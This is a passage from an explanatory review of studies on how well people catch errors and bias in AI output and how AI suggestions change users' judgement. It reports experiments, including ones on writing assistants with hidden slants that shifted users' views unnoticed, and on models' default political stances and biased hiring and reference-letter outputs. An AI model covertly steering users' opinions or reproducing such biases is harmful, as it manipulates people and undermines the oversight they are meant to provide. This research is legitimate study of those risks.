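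The overall figure hides this fall because the raters did better where Sonnet was right. For every 1,000 questions, the numbers work out roughly as follows:

| | Right answers where Sonnet was right (653 questions) | Right answers where Sonnet was wrong (347 questions) | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters without help | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| Raters with the shortlist | 546 | 71 | 617 |

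The raters gained 48 right answers on questions Sonnet got right and lost 56 on questions it got wrong, so their total fell by only 8. Both changes are what one would expect if people simply agreed with Sonnet more often. But the 48 gains don't help a user whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes, because Sonnet made no mistakes on those questions.

For the other kind of help, Google's Gemini model split each question into smaller ones, suggested answers where it was confident and left the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the questions that Gemini got wrong on its own fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On one set of questions about different cultures, Gemini suggested answers to 96% of the smaller questions, so the raters were mostly reviewing its work.

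People often failed to choose the right answer even when it was in front of them. In two of the sets, Shi and colleagues looked at cases where Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another answer on the shortlist was right. Raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time in one set and 16% in the other, which is worse than picking at random. They did not know which answer was Sonnet's top one, so they must have found the wrong answers or the reasons for them more convincing.

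The exact size of the fall is uncertain. Shi and colleagues describe their comparisons as observational, so something other than the AI's help may explain part of it. Their figures only approximate a catch rate, because a rater who rejected the AI's answer and then chose a different wrong one counts as having failed. The researchers also scored raters against answers that the models gave separately, and on two of the sets, those models could search the web but the versions that helped the raters could not.

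The loss matters because people and AI tend to make different mistakes. Sonnet and Gemini often failed on the same questions, while people's errors overlapped less with either model's. Someone who always knew whether to believe Sonnet or the unaided raters would have been right on 78% of the questions. When people saw the AI's answers first, their errors became more like the AI's, which made people less useful as a check on it.

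### Teachers and doctors

Professionals might do better in their own field than online workers do on unfamiliar questions. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's five answers to an exercise, a list of which ones were correct, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. Some saw four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw one, which deserved a 2. The researchers randomly told teachers that either a colleague or an AI system had proposed the grade, then asked them to give their own.

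When the proposed grade was too low, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave grades that were on average 1.4 points from the fair grade, compared with 1.6 points for teachers who thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the distance from the fair grade by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the proposed grade was too generous, the label made no clear difference.

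Believing that a grade came from AI therefore explained only a small part of the error. Even when teachers believed a colleague had proposed the grade, their own grades fell well short of the mark they could have worked out by counting. The experiment had no group without a proposed grade, so it is hard to say how much of the shortfall came from sticking to the proposal. Some of it may have come from teachers' habits, since several commented that they consider illness or family circumstances when grading.

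Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the label's effect to teachers' belief that a strict AI grader is competent. This explanation is weakly supported, because teachers answered the questions about competence only after grading, and on average they rated the AI as less able than the colleague, though the difference was smaller when the grade was harsh.

A 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues was closer to how doctors use generative AI. They gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the doctors failed to correct two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four, according to the summary in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Yet 90% of the doctors called the drafts trustworthy.

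epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Since about two-thirds went out with the error still in them, doctors must have edited roughly a quarter of the faulty drafts without fixing the error. A hospital that treated every edited draft as properly reviewed would have counted these as successes. The experiment was small and simulated, though, and doctors may take more care with real patients.

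Studies of real clinical work are more encouraging. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in hospital pilots used few AI-drafted replies and edited nearly all of those they used. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians often corrected apparent factual discrepancies in AI-drafted notes and toned down wording that was too definite about a diagnosis. These findings show that clinicians notice errors, but not how many they miss.

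The best result comes from notes produced by speech recognition. Human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in these notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare. If the two figures are comparable, reviewers lowered the rate by nearly nine-tenths.

### When people reject good advice

People can also trust AI too little. Some stop using a simple algorithm after seeing it make even minor mistakes that they would forgive in a human adviser. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion.

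Anthis and colleagues tested how errors affect people's willingness to use generative AI. They showed 577 Americans an AI tool's attempts at ten diagrams, of which one, three or five were wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

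People who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the same rate and cared only about their average winnings should have been willing to pay up to 45, 35 and 25 cents. So the participants seem to have greatly undervalued the reliable tool and slightly undervalued the unreliable one. Part of the shortfall may have been reasonable, since they had to write the instructions for the new diagrams themselves and may have doubted their ability. But their bids fell by only 6 cents as the error rate rose from 10% to 50%, so they were not very good at telling a good tool from a bad one. It also made little difference whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams.

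*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which radiologists also gave AI too little weight. AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, whereas extra information about the case did. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence. If both are based on the same X-ray, a smudge on the image could make both wrong, so their agreement should count for less than agreement between two separate tests. In a 2023 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues concluded that unless radiologists could overcome these mistakes, it would usually be best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help.

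Radiologists underrate AI, but people answering film questions follow it almost blindly. A likely reason is that radiologists have a trained opinion to weigh against the AI's, while most people have no opinion about what vehicle a character drove.

Distrust raises the catch rate but also leads people to reject more good output. Someone who rejects every suggestion catches every mistake but gets no benefit from the AI. In Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment, workers with a more negative view of AI showed a milder version of this trade-off. A high catch rate is therefore impressive only if people also accept most of the good output.

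### Do people improve on the AI?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The researchers expressed the differences as Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

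Overall, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people working with the AI 69%. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

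The bird result also implies a high catch rate. The AI was wrong on 27% of the pictures. To reach 90% accuracy, people must have corrected errors on at least 17% of the pictures, or about 63% of the AI's errors, even if they never changed a correct answer to a wrong one. With the hotel reviews, people did more harm by overruling correct answers than good by fixing wrong ones, so they failed even the lowest standard of adequacy, which is to do better than no review.

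Most of these experiments tested choices between fixed options, such as "fake" or "genuine", and few tested generative AI. Results were better for tasks that involved creating something (g = 0.19, compared with −0.27 for decisions), but there were too few of these tasks to rule out an effect of zero. Results may also be improving over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that in studies from 2022 and 2023 alone, people working with AI no longer did clearly better or worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

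Newer evidence does not support this hope. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 54 experiments, because most researchers did not measure the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, with small checks by Vaccaro and colleagues.

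On average, then, people do better work with AI than without it. This is partial evidence that reviewed output is as good as unaided work, but the experiments measured many kinds of performance, including speed and creativity as well as mistakes. Their averages can also hide missed errors, as Shi and colleagues' averages can, because a person who copies a good AI tool will score higher than before while catching none of its mistakes.

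### What helps people catch errors

Knowing the task better than the AI seems to help most, as with the bird pictures, but it does not always protect people. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), an article in AI Frontiers, describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses rated how worried they were about patients in ten real intensive care cases. Some saw an AI system's estimate of each patient's risk of needing emergency attention. Participants were 53% to 67% better at telling emergencies from other cases when the estimates were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A fall of 100% would mean that they could not tell the two apart.

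Some of the misleading estimates concerned cases that the nurses handled easily without AI. The researchers believed the estimates changed how the nurses thought about the patient, which fits the idea that an aid steers attention. They did not think the nurses were being lazy or deliberately leaving the decision to the AI. The raters studied by Shi and colleagues showed a similar but smaller effect. In one set of detailed plans for AI agents, unaided raters recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans, but only 81.2% with the shortlist and 84.9% with Gemini's help. Even skilled reviewers who catch most mistakes unaided can therefore catch fewer after seeing the AI's view.

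People are also better at catching mistakes when they have something definite to compare the output with. This may be why reviewers fix so many speech-recognition errors, since the note should match what the speaker said and a misheard word often makes no sense. Workers in Beck and colleagues' study did far better with misspelt numbers than with errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules.

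Omissions are harder to catch than false statements, because there is no wrong text to notice. *For the record* warns that clinicians may find it particularly difficult to notice what an AI-written note has left out. A doctor who reads "the patient takes aspirin" can ask whether that is true, but if the note omits a penicillin allergy, the doctor has to think of allergies unprompted.

General experience is a poor guide to who will catch errors. In one experiment by Viñas and colleagues, doctors judged how well a treatment worked for patients whom an AI system had classified by their sensitivity to it. Patients recovered just as often without the treatment, but the doctors did not notice. DHInsights reports that the doctors did about as badly as lay people had in an earlier study. According to AI Frontiers, neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover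 from its mistakes.

Confidence with technology may even make things worse. Among the Greek teachers, the AI label clearly affected those who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or rated themselves as good with technology, but had little or no clear effect on the others. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these differences because some could be due to chance.

Feedback may be more useful than experience alone, because it lets people learn where the AI goes wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 had told any participants the right answer after each case. With this feedback, people using AI did slightly better than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = 0.12). Without it, they did slightly worse (g = −0.17),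 though neither figure was clearly different from zero.

The contrast was larger when the AI also explained its answers. People who got explanations without feedback did clearly worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.31), while people who got both explanations and feedback tended to do better (g = 0.30). This may be because an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing unless people have learned which explanations to distrust. But none of the 74 papers compared people with and without feedback on the same task, so the studies that gave feedback may have used tasks that people were better at.

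## Whether users notice and correct bias

A careful reader could have caught most of the mistakes in those experiments, such as a wrong grade or a misheard word, by looking at one output. Some bias is just as visible, as when a draft calls women unsuited to engineering. But bias is often a pattern across many outputs, each of which is acceptable alone. For example, a model may make doctors men too often in its stories, but a user who asks for one story and gets a male doctor cannot see that.

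### How many outputs it takes to see a pattern

Suppose a model makes the doctor a man in 70% of its stories, and that the fair share would be 50%. A user who suspects a bias can count the men in a number of stories and ask whether the count is too far from half to be chance. By the usual convention, the user should conclude that the model is biased only if a fair model would produce such a lopsided count less than 5% of the time. To have an 80% chance of reaching that conclusion, the user needs roughly this many stories:

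n = (1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the fair share and p₁ is the model's actual share. With p₀ = 0.5 and p₁ = 0.7, n is about 47. The user would conclude that the model favours men if at least 31 of the 47 doctors were men. A fair model would produce a count at least that lopsided, in either direction, about 4% of the time. The biased model would produce at least 31 men about 78% of the time.

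Smaller biases take far more stories to detect, and halving the gap from an even split roughly quadruples the number needed. The user needs about 194 stories if the model makes 60% of doctors men, and about 783 if it makes 55% of them men.

Few people would collect this evidence. Someone who asks for two such stories a week would need almost six months to reach 47, and would have to keep a tally. The calculation assumes that the stories are independent, which they may not be if they come from similar requests. And a user who tests for 20 different biases at the 5% level should expect about one false positive.

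The answer also depends on what share the user considers fair. A user who thinks stories should match a workforce in which 60% of doctors are men would need about 180 stories to detect the same model's bias. Two people who see the same count can therefore disagree about whether it shows bias.

Developers are much better placed than users to notice this kind of bias. If 1,000 people each ask for one story, none of them has real evidence of a bias, but a developer who generates 1,000 stories would almost certainly notice it. Relying on users to catch it is therefore a weak safeguard, because each of them sees too few outputs.

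### What systematic measurement takes

Measuring political slant in AI writing properly takes a lot of work. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) define issue bias as a model's consistent tendency to take one side of an issue. They worried that it could sway users' opinions, and they wanted to measure it with requests people really make. Earlier tests had mostly used multiple-choice questions, which few users ask.

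The researchers took 1.77 million opening messages from real conversations with chatbots and extracted 212 political issues, such as AI regulation and capitalism, and 3,916 templates for writing requests, such as "write a blog about" followed by an issue. They worded each issue in a neutral, a positive and a negative way. Combining every issue, wording and template gave 2,490,576 prompts.

Their own tests used a smaller set of 1,000 templates and collected five responses to each prompt, giving 5,000 responses per model for each neutrally worded issue. Another language model sorted the responses on a five-point scale from entirely favourable to entirely critical, with a separate category for refusals. The researchers chose that model after comparing 13 candidates against 500 responses that people had labelled.

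A model counted as having a default stance on an issue if at least half of its responses to the neutral wording fell into the same category. All eight models tested, which were current in November 2024, had a default stance on at least 70% of the issues. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had one on 180 of the 212 issues. It was neutral on 69 of those 180 and clearly for or against on the other 111.

Not all of these stances are faults, since most people would want a model to write critically about domestic violence. But society is divided on most of the issues, and a user who asked for one blog post about one of them would see only a fluent post with a point of view.

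Röttger and colleagues found that the models had strikingly similar biases, so trying another model would not have helped much either. On 20 issues where they could compare the models with American voters, all the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. A user who compared two chatbots might mistake their agreement for balance. However, the models would take almost any side when asked to, although strong default stances were harder to shift. Users can therefore often correct a slant once they know about it.

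### Reference letters

In *"Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model"* (2023), Wan and colleagues had ChatGPT and a smaller model, Alpaca, write reference letters for men and women. The letters tended to emphasize women's warmth and personality, and men's ability and leadership, a difference that can keep someone from getting a job. A manager who asked only for a letter about Kelly would see praise, and might not notice the bias without a letter about an equally good Joseph to compare it with.

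In *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (2024), Wan and Chang tested newer models, including Llama 3 and Mistral. They measured whether a text presents someone as leading and achieving things or as helping others. The models' texts tended to show more gender bias than texts written by people, and the differences were larger between groups defined by both race and gender. Telling the models to avoid the bias worked unreliably and often increased it. These models are now old too, and current ones may do better or worse.

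The manager could check for bias by requesting the same letter with a man's name. This is sensible, but one pair of letters is weak evidence because a model's wording varies even when the name stays the same. The manager would need many pairs to separate the effect of the name from this variation. It would be easier to reread Kelly's letter and check whether it describes her achievements, which can improve the letter whether or not the model is biased.

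### Hiring with a biased assistant

Employers count on people to catch bias in hiring tools. In a survey quoted by the University of Washington (2025), 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools say they do not reject applicants without human review. The university also reports that its researchers had already found bias in three language models that ranked CVs. The models favoured names associated with white people 85% of the time and names associated with women only 11% of the time, and they never favoured a name associated with Black men over one associated with white men.

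Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people would correct such preferences. They asked American online workers to choose three of five candidates to interview for one of 16 jobs, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. Two white men and two Black, Asian or Hispanic men were equally qualified. The fifth candidate was unqualified, and the researchers discarded any trial in which a participant chose him. Each remaining choice had to include two men from one group and one from the other, so the researchers could record which group it favoured. The usable data covered 1,526 decisions by 528 people.

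Participants first chose without AI. They then made three more choices with recommendations that they believed came from an AI system. In fact, the researchers had set the recommendations to be neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. They based the moderate bias on how often three real language models preferred white candidates, and also tested an equal bias in the other direction. For the eight high-status jobs, the results were as follows:

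| Recommendations | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants treated the two groups almost equally when they had no AI or a neutral one. With a moderately biased AI, their choices were about as biased as its recommendations. They resisted only the severe bias, undoing about a fifth of the AI's tilt away from an even split for high-status jobs and a little more for low-status jobs. "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases," lead author Kyra Wilson said in the University of Washington's account.

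Participants could not have detected the moderate bias, because each made only one choice with moderately biased recommendations, and a single choice cannot reveal a pattern. The candidates were equally good, so following the AI was reasonable and harmless in any single case, but together the participants reproduced the whole bias. A recruiter who used the same tool for years would be more likely to notice, though probably only by keeping count.

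The experiment may exaggerate how closely people follow AI. The participants were not professional recruiters, had only four minutes per job and had no strong reason to prefer one qualified candidate over another. Real candidates usually differ more, which gives recruiters reasons to disagree with a recommendation. But those differences also make bias harder to prove, because a recruiter can nearly always give a plausible reason for any single choice.

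Taking an implicit association test before choosing candidates may have reduced participants' bias. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into pairs of categories, in this case race and social status, and employers sometimes use such tests in training. Participants who took it first made choices that were up to 13% less stereotyped than the choices of those who took it afterwards. For high-status jobs, for instance, they favoured Black candidates over white ones more often.

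The evidence for this benefit is weak. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect that differed between high-status and low-status jobs, but none of the comparisons between individual groups was significant. Participants' scores on the test did not predict their choices either. Wilson and colleagues suggest that other ways of reminding people about stereotypes might work as well. Such a reminder may make people favour particular candidates without making them better at judging the AI. It would then reduce bias when the AI shares a common stereotype but could increase it when the AI is biased in the opposite direction.

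### Professionals who knew that the AI discriminated

Users might be better at correcting bias if someone told them about it. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested this with professionals who make hiring and lending decisions (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). The results matter for policy because EU law relies partly on human oversight to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems.

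The researchers first needed applicants whose performance they knew, so they recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to do two tasks. To represent doing a job, participants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. To represent repaying a loan, they played a game in which they borrowed 100 units of money, saw it grow to 300 and decided how much to return.

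The researchers then trained AI systems to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used applicants' gender and nationality along with age, education, income and a score from a short interview questionnaire. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

Finally, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair version and 477 had the generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, an earlier conference paper on the experiment, reports that participants knew which AI they had. The researchers told users of the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and showed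 them how much weight it gave to gender and nationality.

This warning made no measurable difference to how much the professionals relied on the AI. They were equally likely to follow the discriminatory AI and the fair one, and when asked afterwards, they rated the two as equally fair and accurate. Knowing about a bias is therefore not enough if people do not keep it in mind when they decide, or do not think it matters.

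Participants did not follow either AI very closely. Even when an AI most strongly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This may be why *Fair decision-making* (2024), an early summary by the EU Policy Lab, which ran the study, said that people "largely ignored AI advice". The final report shows that the advice still had an effect. The 477 users of the generic AI made more than 5,700 choices in total, and small effects in one direction added up to a measurable bias.

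Participants also lost money by ignoring much of the AI's useful advice, and they still absorbed some of its bias. Bankers with the generic version chose borrowers who returned an average of 110 units, which was about as profitable as picking at random. The borrowers the AI recommended would have returned 120.

The results for gender differed from those for nationality. Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women overall, although the bankers did not. This preference disappeared with the fair AI. The generic AI also moved choices towards men, but the report is inconsistent about how far. Its summary says the generic AI created a bias against women, while its detailed analysis says the AI reduced the bias against men overall and produced a bias against women among male participants.

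The generic AI made participants less likely to choose Italians. The change was largest among Italian participants, who had shown no bias against Italians when they chose alone. Removing nationality from the fair AI's calculations prevented it from adding a new bias but did not remove the bias that German participants already had.

The same thing might not happen in a real bank. The applicants' jobs and loans were artificial, and the professionals saw only six facts about each person. They could not interview anyone or find out later whether they had chosen well. They also had a financial reason to use the generic AI, which would have earned them slightly more than the fair one. Real employers can face the same incentive if a biased system predicts profits better.

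### Seeing a bias and leaving it alone

In interviews after the experiment, some participants gave their employer's interests as a reason for accepting biased advice, a reason that could apply even when they noticed the bias. Gaudeul and colleagues spoke to 13 participants at length and held workshops with seven. Many saw their job as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its rules. One German banker said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy.

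Others said they would follow their organisation's instructions despite their own doubts. Most did not know whether their company had an organised way of preventing discrimination, particularly by AI. They wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule a recommendation and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well. Thirteen volunteers cannot show how common these attitudes are, but their answers show that a user can recognise a bias and still decide not to act, which in a bank mostly harms the applicant.

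People may also feel less responsible when a machine has made the suggestion. Gaudeul and colleagues cite Ghasemaghaei and Kordzadeh, who found that people do not necessarily feel guilty about following a biased algorithm. They explain this as a form of obedience to authority, in which people blame whoever gave the instruction. If that is right, telling users that they have the final say may have little effect unless they also believe they will be held responsible for the result.

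Noticing a bias does seem to help some people. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) gave 260 people biased or unbiased recommendations in a simulated hiring task, and about 60% did not notice the bias. According to Wilson and colleagues, those who did notice relied less on the recommendations. This seems to conflict with the European result, but people who discover a bias themselves may already care about it more than people who read about it in the instructions. The finding therefore does not show that warning everyone would have the same effect.

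### Do people follow advice that fits their stereotypes?

Reviewers can also make bias worse by accepting biased advice and rejecting fair advice. Researchers use the term "selective adherence" for people's tendency to follow advice more readily because it fits their stereotypes. If this is common, human review would let through the recommendations that most need correcting and block some that could correct the reviewer's own bias.

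Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested how people use algorithmic advice in three experiments published in 2023. In the first, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants tended to follow a prediction of poor performance more when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and this tendency was as strong with human advice as with algorithmic advice.

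The effect did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the timing may explain this. The Netherlands had just had a childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results, and civil servants may have been unusually alert to the danger. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers offered it after seeing the result, and the experiment could not test it. The civil servants' training or experience might explain the difference just as well.

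Other experiments give mixed support. In a German hiring study, *Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management to mitigate bias*, participants were less likely to choose a candidate of foreign race if the AI had recommended them. This resembles selective adherence, but participants who saw no recommendations chose many such candidates, which is hard to explain if prejudice was the main cause. The paper suggests people were reacting against the algorithm.

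The Washington experiment suggests the opposite. Participants followed recommendations that contradicted racial stereotypes about as closely as those that matched them, and neither their implicit associations nor their stated beliefs predicted how they responded. Among participants who said the AI's recommendations had not been important to them, choices differed on average from those made without AI by only 4% when the AI was severely biased in the stereotypical direction, but by 49% when it was just as biased in the opposite direction.

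These people seem to have guarded against the familiar bias but missed the unfamiliar one. Wilson and colleagues describe this part of their analysis as exploratory, so it needs repeating. If the finding is replicated, warning users about well-known stereotypes will protect them less well against biases that arise inside AI systems and have no counterpart in society.

Gaudeul and colleagues compared choices made with and without AI in the European experiment and found that people's own preferences had about as much influence in both cases. Users added their own bias to the AI's, but the AI did not clearly make them act on their own bias more. The conference paper concludes that people followed the generic AI more often when it shared their preferences, but showing that they followed it selectively requires a comparison with choices made without it. A banker who prefers German applicants will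 choose many Germans even without advice, and will therefore often agree with an AI that also prefers them.

Selective adherence is therefore possible, but the finding has not replicated reliably. There is better evidence that many people follow a biased system's preferences whether or not they share them.

### Staff who did correct a system

The most encouraging evidence comes from child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which reports the county should investigate. Since 2016 they have had a tool that scores each report for risk. The tool predicts outcomes and does not write text, but the workers are in much the same position as someone reviewing an AI's recommendation.

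In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova used a technical fault that caused the tool to display some wrong scores. The workers had changed their decisions after the tool arrived, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overruling it required a supervisor's approval. Evidently, they could tell at least some of the time that a score did not match the case.

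In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng and colleagues analysed four years of decisions made with the same tool and calculated what would have happened if the county had let the scores decide. The gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases the county investigated would have been 20 percentage points, compared with 9 points under the workers' decisions. In interviews, workers said they considered the whole situation and made allowances for things the tool handled badly.

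A smaller gap does not by itself prove that the workers corrected a bias. If they had replaced about half of the tool's decisions with coin tosses, the gap would also have shrunk by about half, because a coin treats both groups alike, but many decisions would have been worse. The interviews are evidence against this explanation. So is the earlier study, because people who overruled scores at random would not have overruled the wrong ones more often. However, the wrong scores in that study came from a technical fault, so it shows that workers could spot individual errors but is weaker evidence that they could recognise a racial pattern.

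*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compared ways of finding candidates on a real recruitment platform. Recruiters who searched the CVs themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than those from AI alone, and more deliberation by people led to fairer results. Because these recruiters worked without AI, the finding shows that human judgement can be fairer than an algorithm's, but not that people can correct an algorithm's output.

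The child-welfare workers' most important advantage over the people in the hiring experiments was that they had their own information about each case. They spoke to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they could judge the case without relying on the score. The participants in Washington had CVs that the researchers had made equally good, and the European professionals had the same six facts as the AI, so neither group had much basis for saying that a particular recommendation was wrong.

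The workers also used one tool on many similar cases, sometimes for years. Unlike someone who sees one biased recommendation, they had a chance to learn where the tool tended to go wrong. They could discuss difficult cases with colleagues and supervisors. Their employer's purpose was to protect children, so overruling a bad score did not bring them into conflict with it, as some of the European bankers feared would happen with their own employers.

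Most people who use a chatbot to write a reference letter or shortlist a few applicants have little evidence of whether it is biased. Letter writers who know the person well can correct what the draft says about that person, but they rarely see enough letters about other people to know whether the model describes everyone by the same standard.

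## How AI suggestions change the judgement and skill of the user

The child-welfare workers could overrule a wrong score because they had their own view of the family. Users likewise can only find fault with an output by comparing it with what they already know, believe or can do. If using the AI changes what they know or believe, they may approve a faulty output even after careful thought.

Suppose a councillor uses an AI assistant to write a speech about closing a street to cars. Its first suggestion is about lost trade, so she thinks about shops and never considers road accidents. Writing that the closure would ruin the shops may make her believe it more firmly. After several years of writing speeches this way, she may find it harder to build an argument alone or to see what is missing from one.

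The first of these effects resembles anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first figure or idea they meet. *Automation bias in teachers' evaluation of student writing* (2026) gives the example of a detection tool that reports "AI content: 87%", which may shape a teacher's judgement of an essay before the teacher has assessed it in detail. The Greek teachers may have anchored on the proposed grade in the same way, but they could have checked it by counting the correct answers, whereas a writer has no similar way to check an opinion.

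### Writing with an opinionated assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues ran the first experiment on whether opinionated writing assistants change their users' views on a public issue. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue for social media with half of these people and against it with the other half.

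People who used the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good for society, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey after the task, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Each assistant shifted survey answers by about 0.2 standard deviations, which is a small effect. Since the two assistants moved opinions in opposite directions, their suggestions must have caused the shifts, rather than just the presence of an assistant.

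Laziness only partly explains why participants leaned towards the assistant's side. They wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested words, and took only 11.5% of their sentences entirely from the assistant. Those who spent four to six minutes on the post still leaned that way, though only about half as much as those who finished in under 160 seconds.

Few people noticed the slant. Only 10% of those who agreed with the assistant said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it.

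Jakesch and colleagues deliberately made the assistants extreme, and raters judged that 86% of the full sentences the assistants suggested supported the intended side. They also did not measure participants' opinions before the task, and they surveyed them soon after it.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, addressed some of these limits in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants in total, published as *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* in Science Advances in March 2026. Dolan (2026) summarises both for general readers in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

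In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about the use of standardised tests in education. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured the tests, and they ended up nearly half a point more favourable to the tests, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote without help. In the second, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The researchers had recorded each person's opinions weeks earlier. Those who wrote with the assistant had since moved towards the side its suggestions favoured, while those who wrote without it had not.

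About three-quarters of those who used the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most also denied that it had influenced them.

In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

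### Reading an argument or writing it

Williams-Ceci's team also tried to separate the effect of the assistant's arguments from the effect of writing with it. In the first experiment, another group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments and then wrote unaided. Their opinions moved less than those of people who received suggestions as they typed. This supports, but does not prove, the idea that writing a view down helps people adopt it. The assistant also kept offering new suggestions while people were deciding what to say, and this repetition and timing might account for some of the difference.

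The researchers offer several explanations for how writing might change an opinion. People who have written that the death penalty is wrong may adjust their stated view to avoid contradicting themselves, or may infer from their own words that they oppose it. Or the arguments against it may come to mind more easily afterwards. If people only want to appear consistent, the change may not last.

The most troubling result for user review is that opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants in the first experiment who rejected every suggestion. They were not a random group, but that probably doesn't explain the shift. In the earlier experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so a group that accepted none should, if anything, lean away from the assistant's position.

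### Eight weeks of covert argument

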